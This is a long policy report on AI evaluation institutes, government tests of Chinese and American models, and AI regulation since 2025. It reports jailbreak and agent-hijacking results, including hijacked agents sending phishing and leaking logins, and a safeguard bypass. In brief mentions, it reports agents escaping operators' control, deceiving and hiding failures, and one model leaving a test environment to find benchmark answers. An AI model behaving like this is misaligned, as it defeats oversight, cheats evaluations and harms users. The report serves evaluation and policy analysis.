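An institute that translates prompts and reviews answers can catch some mistakes, but it can't easily repeat a test whose result it doubts, so it lacks the independence the FDA had when it reviewed thalidomide. By this measure, not every member of the Network is an independent tester.

### The word "safety" disappears

The US and British institutes and the Network all dropped the word "safety" from their names within ten months. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In June, the US institute became CAISI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI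 Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took the new role of coordinator.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives general reasons for the change, citing long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American officials were more direct about what they wanted from the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI, which is part of NIST, takes part in order to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

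In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. For example, testers should decide on their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and make their main findings clear to non-specialists. Few governments, if any, would object to these recommendations.

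Members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause real-world harm, what to do first when money is short, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report template should be. They had not agreed on how much to publish, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability may help someone reproduce it.

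### What the 2026 guidance asks of a tester

The Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It gives voluntary advice to outside testers who use existing benchmarks, or sets of test questions, and use software to grade the answers.

1. Write down the purpose of the test and define the ability it should measure, including what it leaves out.
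2. Choose a benchmark that measures this ability. Read some of the questions, and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
3. Divide the questions into three separate groups: a handful for exploration, most of the rest for improving the instructions, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Don't look at the final group until the end.
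4. Try to bring out the model's ability, and record every change, including the ones that didn't work. Note whether the safeguards were on.
5. Start with a small trial, then run each question several times. Keep the full logs, the version of the model and the name of the company that hosted it.
6. Compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.
7. Read transcripts to see whether the model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online, or showed signs of knowing that it was in a test.
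8. Report the result with its margin of error.

The third step keeps testers from reporting inflated scores. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a tester uses 4 to explore, 146 to improve the instructions and 50 for the final score. The score on the 146 would probably be too high, because the tester adjusted the instructions until the model did well on those questions. The score on the 50 unseen questions is fairer but less precise. If the model gets 30 right, it scores 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. To distinguish two models 5 points apart, the tester would need a much larger benchmark. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and advises testers to pay attention to the absolute number of questions.

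Several of these steps address problems from the joint exercises. With careful records of settings, testers would have explained the gap in the maths scores sooner, and human checks would reveal a judge that is too lenient in Telugu.

The guidance leaves out much of what people usually mean by AI safety testing, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and experiments on whether a model helps people do harmful things. It refers readers elsewhere for some of these. It also doesn't explain how to interpret the results, so it sets no level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. In the terms used for the other cases, it could improve checking but not strictness.

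UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes separate papers by three members on the questions left open in February. The French institute advised testers with few resources to ask first which decision their results might change. Singapore's paper covered testing whole systems, and Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material. The members plan to write about agents next. The field changes quickly, and by then at least a year will have passed since their own exercise on agents.

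### Whether dropping "safety" changed the work

The Network's published work became narrower after it was renamed. Its second and third exercises examined whether models would help with crimes or leak private data, whereas its guidance under the new name mostly concerns what models can do. The new name may have had little to do with this. Under the old name, the first exercise had tested school maths, and the organisers had said from the start that they were more interested in methods than in results. American priorities had also changed by June 2025, and the United States had stopped taking part in the joint exercises five months before the Network's name was changed to match in December.

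A test of ability can also be relevant to safety. A government can use a test of hacking skill to assess the risk of attacks, and a company can use the same test to choose a product. But the choice of what to test may suffer. An organisation whose stated purpose is to support the adoption of AI has less reason to use its limited time to test whether models deceive their users, which few customers will ask it to measure.

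### Little sign of the method in law or company practice

According to the guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires tests to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure. The code came first, so this requirement can't have come from the guidance. The Network based much of the guidance on a NIST document, AI 800-2, and NIST noted in February that the points of agreement reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts. So far the members have mostly written down together what some of them already recommended separately. Announcements from the Seoul meeting name no law or company that has adopted the guidance.

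Companies could change that by giving more outsiders access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, and discusses how to make the results useful. Common methods would help, since a company could otherwise choose the evaluator whose method gives the most flattering score. The reading test in the first exercise shows how much scores can vary with the method.

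The institutes' software may spread their methods faster than their guidance does. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are free programs for testing AI models, and Singapore put the questions from the language exercise online. A laboratory in Shanghai can use all of these without its government joining the network.

### What leaving China out costs

China's absence probably makes agreement on content easier. Chinese tests check for political statements that most members of the Network would not consider harmful, and leaving these off a joint list of harms would offend Beijing. China's presence would have been less likely to prevent agreement on keeping logs or reporting a margin of error. Even without China, the ten members needed 20 months to produce guidance on one kind of test, so something other than Chinese objections slowed them down.

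Any institute can download and test the many Chinese models with public weights, although the three models that the Network named in its first two exercises were all American or French. Members have much less access to unreleased Chinese models, and Chinese developers have no particular reason to use a method that their own government did not help to write. If a Chinese company and an American one publish scores from different tests, a buyer in Kenya can't compare the scores.

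A small group can also grow. China joined ICH, the drug regulators' council, 27 years after it was founded, when the common guidelines were already in place and Chinese companies wanted to sell drugs abroad. China may want similar access to foreign markets for its AI, but no market requires results from the Network's tests the way markets require regulatory approval for drugs.

### Does measurement survive rivalry better than rules?

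One argument for the Network's narrower focus is that rivals can agree on how to measure a model even when they disagree about what to allow. Measuring a model does not commit a government to anything, and each side gains from knowing what the other's models can do. An accurate test is also useful no matter who invented it.

The American record gives this argument some support. The United States stayed in the Network after its government turned against much of the earlier talk about safety, hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed the draft that the guidance builds on. It might well have left an organisation that tried to agree on binding limits. But it stayed on terms close to its own preferences, and an ally's adoption of American methods is weak evidence that rivals can share them. CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence would make it awkward to invite China.

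Governments also have a reason to compete over measurement, because whoever chooses the test questions decides which dangers are measured. This competition is likely to be mildest where the stakes are lowest. Three institutes could exchange all the code for a school maths test, but the Canadian institute recommends keeping test material on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards confidential, along with what testers learn about jailbreaks. These are the subjects on which governments would gain most from comparing results, but also the ones on which they will find it hardest to show a rival their methods.

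## What government tests show about American and Chinese models

CAISI, the American institute, was testing Chinese models long before the Network published any guidance. It didn't need permission because leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Other governments and several companies have also run tests. Together, these tests give fairly direct evidence on whether Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones, and whether the gap is growing.

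### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

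Small differences in method could hardly explain such a large gap, but the comparison covers only one Chinese developer. CAISI also looked beyond safety. It compared prices, counted downloads and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the test an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

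CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. On one set of hacking tasks, the model scored 50.5 percent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored about 66 percent. CAISI also found that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points, compared with only 7 percent for its answers in English. The published results include no jailbreak or hijacking tests, so they don't show whether Moonshot's safeguards were better than DeepSeek's.

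### GLM-5.2 resists hijacking but helps with exploits

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's defences were much stronger than those of DeepSeek's models, though uneven.

For the hijacking test, CAISI built a simulated office and hid an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each situation, but none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models, which run only on their developers' servers. The tailored attacks are a harder test because a developer can train a model to resist public attacks, but CAISI tried them on only one task.

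No developer has solved this problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, although some models were hijacked far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. So an attack developed against a robust American model may also work on a less robust Chinese one.

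CAISI's tests of harmful requests gave mixed results for GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without mentioning a malicious purpose. Security researchers also develop exploits for legitimate reasons, so refusing these requests would hinder their work. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the test measured the model's willingness to answer but not how much it would help someone make a weapon.

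American companies usually add safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left these on for the American models but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as a person who downloads it would. This is a fair test of what users can get from each model, but a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is, because the company's own online service may block more requests.

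### Kimi K3 attacks a simulated company

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model appeared online and four days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. Because of the hosting arrangements, they could run only a few tests of hacking ability.

One test simulated an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks would usually be harder to attack.

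The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earns points for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage in any task, while the American models reached it in 20 of the 41 on average.

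Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the extra safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability, so the test did not measure whether the public versions would have refused. The test shows that Kimi K3 was less dangerous than the American models mainly because it was worse at hacking.

The Decoder suggests an explanation for that weakness. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from those outputs would have seen few examples of it. If this is right, American safeguards also limited a Chinese model for a while. But a simpler explanation is that Moonshot had not yet trained the model much on such tasks. Its next model was far better at them.

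### GLM-5.3 and a Japanese second opinion

Z.ai delayed its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks in August for more safety testing. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

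These measures did little in outside tests. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks and completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs.

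Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and at first got an average of only 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the new model to do better, so it checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The average rose to 8.34 after the institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, but the institute could not tell which change had raised the score.

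The table converts the Japanese scores to percentages so that they can stand beside the American ones.

| Model | American score on ExploitBench | Japanese score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4%, later 24.4% in the joint test with Britain | 17.5%, then 21.0% with the new settings |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61% (best of three attempts) | 3.8%, then 52.1% with the new settings |

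After the correction, the two governments ranked the three models in the same order. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3, about 54 percent, falls between the two governments' figures. Results on this public benchmark therefore give little sign that CAISI distorts its findings for political reasons. But the first Japanese run shows that an honest tester can badly underestimate a model. A government that relied on that run alone would have thought GLM-5.3 almost harmless.

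### Moonshot removes hacking material from training

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. During training, the model's ability to find and exploit flaws had risen steadily. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

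Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model gets three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
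| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 had three months earlier. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

Removing data about a skill from a model's training can still be more durable than teaching the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, so someone who removes the refusal can use it. If the model never learned the skill, they would have to teach it, which takes data, computing power and expertise.

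Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. According to Maier, the company said the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review. Under the principle of not extending the frontier, Moonshot could release a more dangerous model whenever its competitors had already done so.

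Rivalry between the blocs may have influenced the decision, but Moonshot did not give it as a reason. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and the British and American institutes had just reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A reputation for caution could help Moonshot with foreign governments and customers. The company may also have been responding to pressure at home. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have begun removing the material before the proposal appeared, because the change affected training, but it may have known the proposal was coming.

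### Is Chinese practice improving?

GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's data removal suggest that some Chinese developers took more precautions in 2026 than DeepSeek had in 2025. But the test results don't measure a trend, because CAISI tested different companies with different questions. GLM-5.2 was also more robust than other Chinese models that CAISI tested in 2026, so its results may reflect Z.ai's practices more than those of Chinese developers in general.

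Developers' own publications give a less favourable impression. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers from 2021 to mid-September 2026. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that only nine of these releases, about 1 percent, came with published safety results at launch. Another 16 got them after a median delay of 42 days. Only three of the nine launch documents covered the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, and GLM-5.3's came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous abilities.

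The share of models tested may be higher than 1 percent, because developers may test a model without publishing the results. The count also covers only Chinese developers, so it doesn't measure how much more American developers publish. But foreign regulators can't check or copy tests that are never published.

Safeguards also have to improve to keep the risk constant, because the models keep getting better at hacking. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both helped with every exploit task in tests of whether they would refuse, but GLM-5.3, the newer model, could do far more damage. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.2 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, while GLM-5.3 reached it in 8 of 41 tasks.

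American models have caused serious incidents of a different kind, in which agents at American companies escaped their operators' control. AsiaOne reported in October that Reuters had found no evidence of such escapes by agents running on Chinese models, though it had found at least 20 studies of these agents deceiving, hiding failures or trying to get around restrictions. According to Constantin, however, Kimi K3 did get out of a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A ranking based on how models respond to harmful requests could therefore differ from one based on how well developers control their own agents.

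### Open weights carry the gap across borders

A national ban offers little protection against GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, as with any downloadable model. People who download one can run it without the filters the developer uses on its own service, and they can alter it to remove most of its trained refusals. CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards only by changing the prompts, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. If Moonshot or Z.ai later releases a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

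The weights also reach users in the rival bloc. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best, and said American developers offered no competitive open alternative. American firms that build agents on these models take on their weaknesses, and even firms that avoid them are exposed to attackers who use them.

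Leading American companies have mostly kept their strongest models on their own servers, while Chinese developers have published the weights of theirs. Some American models are also open, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was in the 2025 test. But because the split between open and closed models overlaps with the split between the blocs, part of the apparent national gap in safeguards comes from how the models are released.

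How long closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of attackers' hands depends on how far behind the open ones are. CAISI estimates this by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI scales its charts so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, raising a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

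Other estimates are similar. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that UK AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For GLM-5.3, CAISI estimated a gap of about four months, while Barry, using a different index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated six to seven. A safeguard that exists only on closed American models therefore seems to delay attackers by about half a year at most.

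Defenders can use that time to fix flaws. Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Open-weight models can help defenders too. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used them in its defence when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder.

### Can a rival government be a fair tester?

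CAISI has political reasons to find fault with Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan orders it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to look for security weaknesses and harmful foreign influence in them. Its reports use American models as the baseline. Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a claim that also promotes American products.

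This could bias a measurement of a Chinese model's ability in either direction, since a low score supports Lutnick's claim that American AI dominates and a high one supports the House committee's warning about Chinese models. The incentive is clearer for tests of safeguards, because a bad result supports both arguments. Yet CAISI reported that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 and that jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, findings it would have had little reason to publish if it wanted only to discredit Chinese models.

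Outsiders can check some results better than others. ExploitBench is public, and Japan's institute got similar scores on it. But CAISI created its own tests for hijacking, malicious hacking requests and sensitive biology questions, and it keeps them private. This prevents developers from training their models on the questions, but it also prevents Z.ai from repeating the tests or challenging a particular question. Irregular also found that a Z.ai model did not refuse exploit tasks, which makes CAISI's result on malicious hacking requests more credible, but no similar finding supports the biology result.

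Test results also depend on a model's version and settings. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the same one Z.ai offers its customers, and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. It warned that results from Z.ai's own service might differ, especially for safeguards.

A Chinese institute could settle some of these doubts by running the same kinds of tests on models from both countries, but it would have trouble repeating the tests on American models. CAISI measured the full hacking ability of Claude and GPT models on special versions without their outer safeguards, and only Anthropic and OpenAI can provide those versions. Chinese testers have little access to the strongest American models, even though Chinese developers have made their own models easy for a rival government to inspect.

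## AI rules in Washington, Brussels and Beijing since 2025

Since 2025 the United States, the EU and China have each tightened some AI rules and loosened or delayed others, sometimes within weeks. To find out why, one has to look at when each rule changed and what reason officials gave. Foreign testers can compare American and Chinese models, but they can't tell from test scores why a government changed its rules.

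### The argument that rivalry loosens rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He argues that this belief makes sense only if three assumptions hold.

1. A lead gained by deregulating has to last. Abiri replies that leads in AI disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. But knowledge spreads through open models and through researchers who change jobs, and the cost of matching an older model falls quickly.
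2. Rules have to slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good rules can save time. The FDA's median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and deadlines. A British programme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent.
3. Arriving first has to make a country safer, even after counting the dangers of deploying AI with few rules. Abiri expects the opposite: more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody controls.

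The reply to the first assumption has held up fairly well, since Chinese open-weight models were only about half a year behind at hacking in 2026. But some of Abiri's other figures understate the gap. On one popular test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models scored so close to the maximum that differences in their ability barely showed.

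The second reply is weaker because most of the evidence comes from other industries. Firms had to apply for the British programme, so those that got in may already have been better prepared. Abiri argues that China is no "wild west" by pointing out that its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. But the case also shows that a rule can delay a developer by about as long as the gap between the two countries.

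Much therefore depends on the third assumption and on what a country can do with a lead of a few months. It can use the lead for defence, for example, as when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. That lead was useful because the company restricted access to the model, so it is a reason to want a lead but not to drop safeguards.

Even if Abiri is right that loosening rules is a mistake, governments might still loosen them. His evidence that they do is largely speeches and company submissions. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. A politician who dislikes regulation for other reasons would also have good reason to say this.

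In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Competitive dynamics were among the five rated most severe, and the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from them within five years was 16.6 percent. The definition covered races between companies as well as between states, so the result doesn't show which kind worried the experts more.

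### The argument that fragmentation is workable

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* takes a much calmer view. It describes incompatible rules in the EU, China, American states and dozens of other places as "not a failure" but a new reality that companies can learn to navigate. On this view, governance will develop where organisations use AI, such as banks that decide on loans, laboratories that develop diagnostics, and city governments.

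This argument is persuasive for the uses the article discusses. If Brazil and Japan regulate automated lending differently, a bad rule in one country mostly harms borrowers there, and the other country can learn from it. The argument is less persuasive for a model that helps people attack computers anywhere. The article is also about rules that differ, while Abiri is concerned with rules that get weaker, so both could be right.

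Luke Kemp and his co-authors argued in *Global Policy* that a well-designed central global institution could help, but that getting locked into an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. Others want to keep the separate rules and coordinate them better. In a policy dialogue reported by Kyosovska, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), participants agreed that fragmentation can cause problems unless someone deliberately maps and coordinates the rules.

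The cost of complying with many rules could reduce their reach. Writing in ProMarket, Johannes Fritz and Tommaso Giardini counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year. They fear that companies will avoid whole markets rather than work through each set of requirements. A strict country would then lose its influence over the companies that avoid it.

### Washington loosens federal rules, and the states don't follow

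On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House said the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform in the summer of 2024, so the election explains the timing much better than the Chinese model R1, which DeepSeek released on the day of the revocation. A week later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that R1 had proved the decision right.

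The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It directed agencies to remove rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. But it also gave CAISI more models to test and called for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. The same day, Trump signed an order, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), that set the goal of getting other countries to adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models". The administration therefore wanted its lighter rules to spread abroad, much as Brussels had wanted its stricter rules to spread.

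State laws were a bigger obstacle to the administration than foreign ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December Trump tried again with an executive order seeking "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”*, 2025). It called for a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws while still protecting children and copyright, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on pressure. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*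 notes that it restricted federal funding, including money for broadband, for states that did not comply.

Three large states regulated frontier developers anyway. California had passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar law within days of Trump's order, and Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. All three require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). MeriTalk reported that the Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

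*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the law's auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards. A company that promises little can pass easily. The audits should therefore improve compliance, but they won't make the standards stricter. They don't begin until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law starts to take effect.

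Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all of them. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers put the three states' share of the American AI market at roughly 40 percent. This is another case of the California effect, and it happened despite federal opposition. It also helped that each new law built on the earlier ones, because incompatible rules would have given companies a stronger case for a federal override.

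### A review of new models, cut from 90 days to 30

By spring 2026 administration officials feared attacks on critical networks, because Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. They drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily show such models to the government before releasing them.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that, according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the decision reportedly followed calls from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and from other technology industry leaders.

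On 2 June he signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Others in the industry had expected the government to ask for more than 30, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

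Vogel and Kagan could not tell how much stricter older rules would have been without foreign competition, but in this case the draft survives for comparison. The signed order was stricter than the rules of the previous 16 months, which had included no such review, but it gave the government only a third of the time in the draft. Trump linked the delay to China in his remark, but that doesn't prove that China explains the whole 60-day cut, since the companies that had been calling him would have preferred a shorter review anyway.

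### The order to cut off Anthropic's models

The Trump administration forced a leading AI model off the market ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing. The dates below come from Anthropic and ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, goes to a few trusted defenders. |
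| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic switches both off for everyone. |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. Mythos 5 remains limited to approved American organisations. |

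The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had to shut out Americans too. The government never published its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic.

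Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It later emerged that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same code. If that is right, the ban did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but other testers could check it because the models it named were already available.

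The intervention made the safeguards stricter. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to the company, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The ratings would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to discover. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was.

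Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Another company couldn't test its own model against that standard. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Without the text of the order, outsiders can't rule out that this earlier dispute played a part. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

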